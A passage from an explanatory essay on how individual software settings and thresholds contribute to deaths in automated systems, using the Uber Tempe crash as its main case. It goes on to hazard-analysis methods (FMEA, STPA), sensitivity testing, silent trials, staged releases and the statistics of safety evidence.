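The first premise has the best support. Harm can jump when a setting has an all-or-nothing effect. The Patriot battery at Dhahran kept tracking until its range gate had drifted past a certain point, and then it lost the target altogether. A small effect can also add up across many people. But many settings make little difference. In one emergency department, lowering the sepsis threshold caught only a few more cases.

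The evidence for the second premise consists mostly of counterexamples, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had expected to be "fairly subtle". They show that the size of a change can be a misleading guide to its risk, but not how often it is. The premise could hold even if large changes were much riskier than small ones. Suppose a company makes 100 large changes a year, of which 10% are dangerous, and 1,900 small ones, of which 1% are. That makes 10 dangerous large changes and 19 dangerous small ones, so reviewing only the large changes would miss about two-thirds of the dangerous ones. The claim about seniority is largely untested, because companies seldom disclose who approved a change.

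The conclusion also assumes that people can recognise dangerous changes in advance and that review then stops them. The invented company would have to examine 100 small changes to find each dangerous one, so it would need a quick way to sort them. Review can fail even when reviewers notice something wrong, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

### Three tests for a decision

Three questions help to separate a decision that caused a death from a decision that was wrong:

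- **But-for test:** would the death have occurred without the choice?
- **Better-option test:** was a better option available at the time?
- **Expected-harm test:** did the choice raise expected harm overall, counting everyone it affected and how likely each outcome was?

The but-for test, which lawyers also use, counts a decision as a cause of a death if the person would have lived without it. That covers a great deal, including a pedestrian's decision to leave home on the day she was killed. The test can also miss causes, as when a hospital sets an alarm threshold too high and leaves nobody on the ward to hear the alarm. Correcting either mistake alone wouldn't save the patient, so neither passes the test, although together they explain the death.

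The other two tests are about the quality of the decision, because a choice can cause a death and still have been the best one available.

### Causes of the Tempe crash

Several choices behind the death in Tempe pass the but-for test, at least probably:

| Single change | Likely result | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watches the road | Car stops or hits her more slowly | Depends on how fast she would have reacted |
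| Volvo's automatic braking stays on | Car misses her in 17 of 20 simulations | Volvo ran the simulations and assumed perfect sensors |
| Software keeps her past positions | Car has room to stop | Distances are approximate |
| Uber removes only the one-second delay | Car still hits her, somewhat more slowly | Estimate leaves out the brakes' response time |
| Uber keeps a second person in the car | Unknown | That person's job included logging events on a laptop |

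The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The lower figure is measured from when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, and apparently subtracts the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. That would understate the time available, because a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed. The car was then 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 22, which left the operator roughly 2.6 seconds to start braking. Given drivers' reaction times to unexpected hazards at night, an attentive operator would probably have stopped in time.

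The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

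The statement of probable cause doesn't mention any software rules. The report's separate findings cover the software's inability to predict the pedestrian's path, the rule against braking only to make a crash less severe, and the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic braking. Someone who reads only the probable cause will learn that the operator looked away, but not why the car depended on her to brake.

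The technical account of why the car didn't stop by itself is compatible with the NTSB's explanation of why the person responsible for stopping it didn't do so. The NTSB does not assign blame when it determines a "probable cause", and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages.

The rule that discarded past positions does badly on the better-option test, because keeping them required no new sensors and Uber later did so. The expected-harm test is harder to apply, because Uber has not published how often old positions produced false paths. The one-second delay is easier to defend, and the NTSB accepted that a short delay could be reasonable.

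### The operator as a "moral crumple zone"

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person. The term applies when people blame someone who had only limited control over what the system did. Elish opens with the Tempe operator, who then faced possible criminal charges.

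Elish's first full case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because another reading wrongly suggested there was too much water. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

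The Tempe operator had more control than that, with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone, against company policy. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She wasn't looking at the road, and the system hadn't given her false information about it.

Yet Uber had made this failure more likely and its consequences worse. In the autumn of 2017, it went from two operators per car to one, partly to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. It had no dedicated safety manager.

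Elish's charge therefore applies less to the investigation than to how people are likely to read the probable cause. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: the federal regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle administrators, and Uber.

### Many failures and one organisation

Another objection is that no single decision causes an accident in a complex system. The sociologist Charles Perrow called Three Mile Island a "normal accident", meaning that a system with so many tightly linked parts was bound to fail eventually. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) draws on the psychologist James Reason, who described accidents in which an unlikely combination of failures breaches every defence. Reason distinguished active failures, such as an operator looking away, from latent ones, which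 can go unnoticed for years and usually include bad settings. The physician Richard Cook concluded that it is a mistake to single out one "root cause", since no single failure is enough to cause an accident.

Cook's point is a good reason not to speak of *the* cause of a death, but individual settings still matter. Suppose a death requires four independent failures, each present on 1 trip in 100. Such deaths will happen about once in 100 million trips. If a setting makes one of those failures permanent, such deaths will happen about once in a million trips, or 100 times as often, even though the other three failures are still necessary.

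Failures in real systems are often linked, which makes them more dangerous. Uber's software relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The company had also removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, so one person's lapse could make most of the car's safeguards ineffective.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects to looking for causes in chains of events at all. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains her argument that such chains tend to isolate technical faults and operator errors and overlook the wider conditions that produced them. The paper's example is a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Tesla's first statement said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed a white lorry against a bright sky. Federal investigators also found that the car's design let the driver disengage from driving for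 long periods. Under Leveson's approach, investigators ask which safety constraint was missing and who should have enforced it.

This objection has merit because a company that corrects one setting but keeps the process that produced it may get the next one wrong. But organisations change slowly. Uber rewrote its tracking and braking rules within about nine months of the Tempe crash but expected a full safety management system to take until 2024. In the meantime, the safety of people crossing the road in front of its cars depended on those rules. Appicharla notes that some researchers also think the emphasis on management has gone too far and should be better balanced with attention to front-line errors.

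### Judging a choice after the outcome

Anyone who examines a setting after a fatal failure already knows that somebody died. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of experiments from 1975, found that people who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than people who did not know. They were largely unaware of this effect, called hindsight bias, and overestimated what they would have known beforehand. Attempts to replicate these particular experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications and one successful one, which had 890 participants.

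Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the odds are known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

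The physician faced the same odds in both versions. If the 92% who survive live to 70 on average, surgery gives a patient an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. By that measure, surgery was a good choice even for the man who died.

The original sample was only twenty students, but a larger study found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings differed between the two outcome groups by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, ratings differed by 0.64.

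Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome may still be useful evidence of what the decision-maker knew, or help people estimate the risk of similar decisions in future. Once those facts are known, it is a mistake to let the outcome further change the judgment of the decision.

NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the agency's report. This could be hindsight, but Uber's training for jaywalkers shows that the company knew about the hazard before anyone died. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen how changing labels would hide a pedestrian's path. Training materials, test results and warnings from before an accident are the best protection against hindsight, because the people who wrote them didn't know the outcome.

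Hindsight also affects which decisions people examine. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so there are no accident reports for the trips on which Uber's one-second delay prevented a needless stop. Fatal cases can show that a setting can cause deaths, which is all the first premise requires, but not how often it does so or whether it does more harm than good. The sepsis and mammography studies are more useful for answering those questions because they include patients for whom the threshold worked.

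### A setting that prevents five deaths and causes two

Suppose a company with a large fleet of driverless cars adds a half-second delay before emergency braking. The delay stops its cars from braking hard at false alarms and being hit from behind, but it also makes them slower to brake for real pedestrians. Expected deaths in a year are:

| Braking rule | Deaths in crashes from behind | Deaths of pedestrians whom immediate braking would save | Total |
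|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate braking | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Half-second delay | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay only when a vehicle is close behind | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two pedestrians then die, as expected. The delay caused both deaths under the but-for test, but it was a better decision than immediate braking under the expected-harm test because it reduced expected deaths by three.

The better-option test gives different results for the two deaths. If the cars already had rear-facing sensors, engineers could have limited the delay to times when another vehicle was close behind. That would have saved the pedestrian who was hit by a car with an empty road behind it, so it is fair to criticise the company for that death, even though its decision saved lives overall. Of the three rules, only immediate braking would have been better for the other pedestrian, and it would have led to more deaths elsewhere.

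The expected-harm test has to use the averages, not one year's results. If deaths occur independently, the delay will by chance cause more deaths than it prevents in about one year in twelve. An inquiry held after such a year could easily find fault with a sound rule.

The total also doesn't show who bears the risk. The delay mainly protects people in vehicles and endangers pedestrians, who may get no benefit from the cars. Someone could accept all the figures and still reject the delay as unfair to pedestrians.

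### Identifiable and statistical victims

The two pedestrians are identifiable victims, but the five people the delay saved are statistical lives, because nobody, including those five, knows who they are. This makes it easy to give the two deaths too much weight when judging the rule.

A technical decision can also cause deaths that can't be individually identified. Suppose a badly chosen alarm threshold raises the risk of death among 50,000 hospital patients from 2% to 2.1%, so that 1,050 die instead of 1,000. If the threshold saved nobody, it caused 50 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 1,050 is only 50 in 1,050, or about 5%. Courts in civil cases usually ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, and under that test every family would lose on these figures alone.

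The hospitals might not notice either, because a hospital that treats 2,000 of these patients would expect 42 deaths instead of 40, and chance alone commonly moves the number up or down by about six. The five-year limit in the UK liver score also has no identified victims.

If investigators judged such settings one death at a time, they would find no fault with a threshold that caused 50 deaths, and they would blame a braking delay that prevented three more deaths than it caused. They can instead compare death rates under different settings, across enough patients or miles to tell a real difference from chance.

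## Finding the consequential settings before deployment

Comparing death rates can reveal a harmful setting only after it has affected thousands of people. To find such settings before deployment, engineers have to work out from the design which ones could kill someone, then test those in simulation or on stored records.

A hypothetical hospital alarm system gives every ward patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when the score reaches 60. If the nurse dismisses the alert, the system sends no more alerts about that patient for six hours.

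### An inventory of settings

The first job is to list every setting, with its value, the reason for it, the person who answers for it, the evidence behind it and the range over which anyone has tested it. Part of the hospital's list might look like this:

| Setting | Value | Reason | Owner | Evidence | Tested range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | 60 | Flags 70% of patients who deteriorate | Head of critical care | 10,000 past stays | 40 to 80 |
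| Silence after a dismissal | 6 hours | Nurses complained about repeat alerts | Nobody | None | 6 hours only |
| Entry for a missing blood test | Normal result | Supplier's default | Supplier | Unknown | Unknown |

The gaps in the table are its most useful part. Someone had a sensible reason for the six-hour silence, but nobody is responsible for it or has tried another value. The last column should also cover conditions of use. For the Patriot battery's clock, that column would have had to include how many hours of continuous running the Army had checked.

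Engineers can extract many values automatically from configuration files. They also have to search for numbers written directly into the code and ask suppliers about settings that customers can't see. Some rules, such as what the software enters when a test result is missing, may not look like settings.

### Starting from parts that fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest ways to look for hazards in advance. The US Department of Defense was using such methods by the early 1960s, according to Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*. In hospitals it usually works like this:

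1. Choose a high-risk process and assemble a team from several professions.
2. Draw the process as a flowchart.
3. List how each step could fail, with the causes and effects.
4. Score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection.
5. Multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number", and deal with the highest numbers first.

For the invented alarm, a team might produce this:

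| Failure | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server stops calculating scores | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |
| Nurse's phone loses its connection | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 |
| Blood test result arrives late | 5 | 7 | 6 | 210 |

The six-hour silence isn't there, because the software is working as designed when it stays silent. A careful team might still find it by listing "nurse dismisses an alert about a patient who is getting worse". But in the most dangerous case the nurse makes no mistake either, because the patient is well when the nurse dismisses the alert, and the patient gets worse an hour later.

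Multiplying the scores also causes problems. A failure that kills the patient (10), almost never happens (1) and is very hard to notice (9) gets a risk number of 90, less than half that of a late blood test. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the scales only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Many radiotherapy teams work around this by also examining every failure above a certain severity, whatever its risk number. In one study reviewed by Hindmarsh and colleagues, the team listed 216 possible failures and picked out 47 by risk number and 27 by severity.

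Shebl and colleagues also checked whether such teams anticipate the failures that occur. Two teams at English teaching hospitals analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Of 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years, the teams had listed the type of failure behind 13. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common problem in the reports. The sample is small and staff don't report everything, but a team that had read the reports first would have listed omitted doses.

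### Starting from actions that are unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts from control actions, which are the commands that one part of a system gives another, such as an instruction to brake or an alert to a nurse. Analysts look for circumstances in which giving a command, or failing to give it, would be dangerous, even if every part works.

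A threshold in an airliner's software shows why this approach suits settings. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in the air, so the software must detect a landing before allowing reverse thrust. On the Airbus A320 that crashed in Warsaw in September 1993, the software checked for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. Reverse thrust was unavailable for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. Thomas (2018) points out that the software had worked as designed. Airbus later cut the load threshold to 2 tons.

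In STPA, analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a radiotherapy study, lists losses ranging from harm to the patient to damage to the department's reputation. For the invented alarm, it is enough to list one loss, a patient's death or lasting injury. The matching hazard is that a patient deteriorates for more than 30 minutes without a clinician assessing them.

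The analysts then draw the system as a set of control loops. The software alerts the nurse, the nurse treats the patient or dismisses the alert, and measurements from the patient go back to the software. For each command in the drawing, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The results for the alert to the nurse might be:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A patient gets worse during the silence and the software sends nothing |
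| Given when harmful | An alert about a patient whom a doctor is already treating calls the nurse away from someone else |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The alert arrives when the silence ends, hours after the patient got worse |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The alert disappears from the nurse's phone before she has read it |

Next, they write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. In one, a patient who has just walked to the bathroom at 14:00 has a fast pulse and a score of 62. The nurse checks him, finds him well and dismisses the alert. At 15:30, an infection pushes his score to 85, but the software sends nothing until 20:00, four and a half hours later. The nurse meant only that the patient was well at 14:00, but the programmers had made a dismissal silence alerts for six hours. The silence may even reassure her if she expects another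 alert when a patient gets worse.

Reversing the unsafe action gives a safety constraint that the software must alert a nurse within 15 minutes if a patient gets worse after an alert is dismissed. The hospital could meet this constraint in different ways, such as shortening the silence or ending it early when the score rises 10 points above its value at the dismissal. The 10-point threshold would be a new setting and need its own line in the inventory.

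Engineers can also use the scenario as a test. They enter a score of 62, dismiss the alert, enter a score of 85 after 90 minutes, and check that a new alert arrives within 15 minutes. They should also test a slow decline, with the score rising 4 points every 15 minutes. If the software compares each score with the previous one, it will never detect a 10-point rise, and the patient's score could reach 100 without another alert. If it compares each score with the score at the dismissal, it will send an alert after 45 minutes. Finally, engineers should hold the score at 62 after a dismissal and check that no alert arrives for six hours.

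### How well the two methods work

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, in much less time and for much less money. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. That is a good kind of test because it rules out hindsight, but their handbook gives no figures for it, and both authors have a stake in the method.

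There is little independent evidence. Of the 62 radiotherapy studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. One team applied both to the same radiosurgery process and listed 132 failures using FMEA, and 83 unsafe actions with 472 scenarios using STPA. These counts don't show which method is better, because a long list may contain many trivial items and still omit the one that matters. They do give a rough idea of how much reviewers would have to read.

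There is better evidence that this stage is worth the effort at all. Drawing on long experience with aircraft and other critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that didn't cover the danger, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. This is a reason to look hard for hazards before checking code. Hospitals may still miss some, since aviation does even with more money and practice than most of them have.

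Teams often miss hazards because they define the system too narrowly. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against analysing only the algorithm when the danger lies in the whole service, including the people who use it. A team that studied only the alarm software would find that it followed its six-hour rule correctly, and could miss the hazard. Dobbe makes the same point about AI in general, arguing that a highly reliable component can still be part of an unsafe system. In radiotherapy, errors have come more often from workflow than from equipment or software failures, according to a professional task group cited in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*.

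Leveson and Thomas consider the four kinds of unsafe action provably complete, but analysts can still miss scenarios that lead to those actions. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

Both methods take staff away from other work. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a test of FMEA in a children's department, where the researchers considered eight analysed processes a good result given the time it takes and the shortage of staff. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the recommended fixes also tended to add to a department's workload, which matters when an alarm's users already have too much to do.

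### Measuring harm as a setting changes

If a team suspects that a setting is consequential, it can run a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the setting over its plausible range and measuring the effects. Whether the analysis is useful depends on what the team measures.

The hospital could replay 10,000 stored stays, in which 500 patients deteriorated, with different lengths of silence. The replay assumes that nurses dismiss every alert at once. Invented results might be:

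| Silence after a dismissal | Deteriorating patients flagged at least once | Patients whose alert came over an hour late | Alerts in 12 hours about a patient who stays at 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 0 | 48 |
| 1 hour | 350 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 hours | 350 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 hours | 350 | 25 | 3 |
| 6 hours | 350 | 41 | 2 |

The share of deteriorating patients flagged, the usual measure of accuracy, is 70% in every row. The silence begins only after a patient's first alert, so it can't change whether that patient is flagged. A team that looked only at that column would conclude that the setting was harmless.

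Cutting the silence from six hours to two would prevent 35 of the 41 long alert delays, but would add four alerts per shift about each patient who stays at 62. Cutting it to one hour would prevent the last six delays but add another six alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how nurses react to the extra alerts, which can't be determined from old records.

Harm can also move between groups while the total stays about the same, as the baseline year in the UK's liver score showed. A team should therefore measure harm separately for each group the setting might affect.

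Varying one setting at a time can miss dangerous combinations. An analyst who tested only Uber's one-second braking delay might have judged it safe, because even without the delay, another rule would have kept the car from braking hard in Tempe. Testing every combination is rarely possible, because ten settings with five values each give nearly 10 million combinations. But ten settings form only 45 pairs, and testing every combination of values for each pair takes 1,125 runs.

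### Models that differ only by chance

Developers make some choices that affect a model's behaviour without realising they are choices. Training usually starts from random numbers, which the computer generates from a "seed" that developers often pick without any thought. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that the seed can affect how the model behaves. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but may behave differently elsewhere. The standard test doesn't reveal these differences because its data is like the training data.

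Researchers trained 10 models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The researchers tested them on 3,712 standard images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUC varied more between models on the new camera, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four cameras in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic using the new camera could therefore set the same threshold for both models and get a different balance of missed cases and false alarms from each.

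A similar experiment with 10 models for skin conditions gave weaker results. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but only one of the four types tested showed more variation than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). With four tests, the probability of getting at least one p-value that low by chance is about 11%, and D'Amour and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

The spread between models is easier to see with everyday photographs. Fifty models that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on a standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, or 24 times as much.

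The experiment closest to the hospital alarm used 15 models that predict sudden kidney injury from patients' records. On the standard test, they scored similarly, between 34.6 and 36.6. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models did worse, and their scores spread out. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, mostly at different moments or for different patients. Evidently, the models relied to different degrees on when staff order tests, and a hospital can change that timing by altering its ward rounds.

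These results are old and come from models much smaller than today's, but the underlying difficulty remains. In 2025 the National Academies concluded that engineers can't yet specify precisely what a large vision model should do, so they have to rely on testing, including tests for misleading cues. Their example was a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. The mammography studies of 2026 found that a change of machine still disrupts commercial AI products. Because those studies used finished products, they can't show how much of the trouble came from chance in training.

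A developer can train several models with different random seeds and give them all the same stress tests, such as images from unfamiliar cameras, altered records or particular groups of patients, to see whether the seed changes the results. D'Amour and colleagues found that doing well on one stress test was often a poor predictor of doing well on another, so the developer needs to run more than one. Each result applies only to the trained model that was tested, so the developer also needs to repeat the tests after retraining.

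### Too many settings to review

A large system can have thousands of settings, too many for any team to write scenarios for them all. A team can rank the settings by the worst harm each could cause, and write scenarios only for those at the top.

Suppose the hospital's software has 4,000 settings. Engineers first run the replay with each one at its lowest and highest plausible value, which takes about 133 hours of computer time at a minute per run. They keep every setting whose change noticeably increases late alerts, missed alerts or the load on nurses. The replay can't reveal harm that nobody programmed it to measure, so they also add by hand any setting that can delay or silence a warning, start an action without a person involved, or change who gets treatment.

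If this leaves 200 settings, a team that spends 15 minutes on each needs 50 hours. For each setting, the team can work out whether it could lead to one of the listed hazards, how many people it would affect, and whether anyone could step in before the harm was done. The team should rank the settings by severity first. If it multiplied severity by a guessed probability, a setting that could kill someone might rank too low to be examined further because nobody expected it to matter. Perhaps 40 settings would then get a full analysis, with scenarios, constraints and tests.

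The sorting will make mistakes, and the team can estimate how many by checking a random sample of the settings that were put aside. If the team checks 100 of the remaining 3,800 and finds none that are dangerous, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of them are. That still allows for more than 100 dangerous settings.

Engineers can also reduce the number of settings that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting a simple, well-tested "guard" around a component that nobody can fully check. The hospital could add a separate rule that alerts a nurse whenever a patient's blood oxygen falls below a fixed level, regardless of the model's score or how recently someone dismissed an alert. Mistakes in hundreds of the model's settings would then be less likely to kill a patient whose oxygen is falling. Reviewers would check the guard's threshold first. Patients who deteriorate with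 normal oxygen would still depend on the model.

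## Testing a change and checking that a fix worked

A hospital that finds a dangerous setting still has to change it safely. Replaying old records suggested that shortening the invented alarm's silence would prevent most of its long delays, but that prediction could be wrong, and the change could break something that works now.

Before editing the software, the hospital should write down what it expects the change to do and what result would make it withdraw the change. For example, it might expect fewer late alerts and decide to withdraw the change if alerts per nurse rise by more than 20%. If it chooses its criteria after seeing the results, it can nearly always find a measure that improved.

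### Regression tests, replay and simulation

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that worked before. Engineers keep a library of situations, each with its correct response, and run the new version on all of them. Whenever they fix a fault, they add the situation that revealed it, so that the fault can't return unnoticed. The tests have to run the whole system, not only the part that changed. Even then, they can't detect faults in situations missing from the library.

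Learned models make this harder because an update can change many answers at once, some of them for the worse, as happened with the mammography AI tested in Norway. A team can deal with this by listing cases the system must always get right, such as a patient with dangerously low blood oxygen, and limiting how many other answers may change from right to wrong.

In a replay, engineers run the new version on recordings from real use. These contain late blood tests, dirty sensors and other problems that engineers might not think to include in a test. But a recording can't react to what the new version does. If new driving software brakes two seconds earlier than the original car did, the driver behind it in the recording still responds to the original braking. In a hospital, an earlier alert might lead to earlier treatment, but the patient's record shows only how the illness progressed without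 it. A replay is therefore most reliable until the new version first acts differently from the original.

Engineers can use simulation to calculate how other people would respond and to vary one event thousands of times. The results depend on the engineers' assumptions about sensors and human behaviour. For example, if every traffic cone in a simulated road closure stands upright, the simulation won't show what a car does after a lorry has flattened some of them.

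### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system runs on live data but its output affects nobody. The trial can detect problems that stored data may hide, such as a laboratory that now sends its results late. A driverless-car company can do something similar by running new software alongside the version that is driving and recording where the new software would have acted differently.

A silent trial can reveal an excess of flags within weeks, as the London trial of Google's mammography AI did. If a clinic expects its AI to flag 6% of women, it would expect 30 flags among the first 500, give or take about five. An AI that flagged 11.3% would produce about 56, far more than chance would explain.

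A rise in missed cancers takes much longer to detect. About four of those 500 women would have cancer. If the AI's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 70%, it would flag about three of them instead of three or four. To detect the fall reliably, the clinic would need roughly 25 to 30 confirmed cancers, which means screening 3,000 to 4,000 women and waiting for their diagnoses.

Silent trials also keep a system from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. In the silent test of Epic's revised sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, the scores could not change anyone's treatment. Once alerts are live, a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, and the warning will then look like a false alarm in the records.

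For the same reason, a silent trial can't measure whether alerts help patients or how staff respond to them.

### Staged release

A staged release gives a new version to a small group first and expands only if the results are acceptable. It exposes some people to any remaining faults, but fewer than an immediate full release would. Suppose a company has 4,000 driverless cars, each of which meets one closed lane a day, and an update makes them enter one closed lane in 1,000:

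| Share of cars with the update | Closed lanes met in a week | Expected wrong entries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 280 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 10% | 2,800 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 100% | 28,000 | 28 | Almost 100% |

The company would probably miss the fault at the 1% stage but would probably find it at the 10% stage, after about three entries instead of 28. If it stopped at the first entry, there would be even fewer. But a two-week staged release can't reveal a fault that appears only in winter or in a city the cars haven't reached.

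The company needs to decide in advance what would make it stop the release. A single rare and dangerous event may be enough. For common events, such as hard braking, it should compare updated cars with cars without the update and account for the false alarms that repeated checks can cause. If it tests each day's new data separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks.

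It also needs to be able to restore the old version quickly (a rollback). OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o. A rollback doesn't undo harm, and it brings back any fault that the update was meant to fix. The old version may also no longer suit the system around it. For example, restoring an old mammography threshold after an upgrade to the machines could bring back thousands of false flags.

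A partial release also allows a fairer comparison than a full one. At the Nairobi clinics that tested an AI tool, some clinicians used it and others did not, so a seasonal outbreak would have affected both groups. If the clinics had instead compared the periods before and after a launch, an outbreak could have looked like an effect of the tool.

Even the Nairobi study, with almost 40,000 visits, was far too small to show a similar effect on a rare outcome. Diagnostic errors fell by 16% in that study. If one visit in 1,000 ended in a death, reliably detecting a 16% reduction in deaths would take roughly 560,000 visits in each group.

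A hospital that plans to update every ward can still test the update by switching the wards over in random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. The hospital then compares each updated ward's results with that ward's earlier results and with those of the wards still waiting.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each trial has a chance p of ending in a harmful event. The chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

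- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- for small p, this is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05
- pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n

If a hospital sees no harm after 600 dismissed alerts, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 200 (3/600), according to the statistical rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars, using a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that a driverless fleet is no worse would take 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave for Waymo in October 2025, that would take more than two and a half years. Waymo changed its software several times in the following 13 months. NHTSA also reported that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3 per 100 million, almost three times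 the human rate.

A car that is much safer than a human driver could also easily fail this test:

| Car's true death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 0.3 | 74% |

After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Companies therefore have to rely partly on more common events, such as collisions, hard braking and entries into closed lanes. These give faster results, but someone has to show that they are related to deaths.

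The rule of three assumes independent trials, but results from cars in the same fleet often aren't independent. If the software handles an unusual road closure incorrectly, every car that passes it may make the same mistake. A thousand correct passes of the same closure therefore provide much less evidence than correct passes of a thousand different closures.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

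Some evidence gathered before an update still applies after it. For example, an update to the braking rules doesn't change the strength of the brakes or how often cars encounter closed lanes. If every update reset the mileage count to zero, no driverless car could ever accumulate 275 million miles of evidence.

Evidence about the car's behaviour carries over to a new version as far as it acts the same way as the old one. Suppose engineers replay 10 million recorded miles and the new version acts differently in 1,000 of them. The old record is then reasonable evidence about the other 9,999,000 miles, and engineers can concentrate on the 1,000 that changed. The risk could still change a lot, because those 1,000 miles could include every mile in which a pedestrian was crossing. The recordings also come from places where the old version drove, so they provide little evidence about a new city.

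A company could instead give old miles less weight than new ones. If each counts as a fifth of a new mile, 100 million old miles count as 20 million. The company should base the weight on evidence, such as how closely each earlier version's incident rate matched the previous version's. If its recent fixes turned out to be incomplete, it has less reason to expect the next one to be complete.

### Waymo's freeway closures

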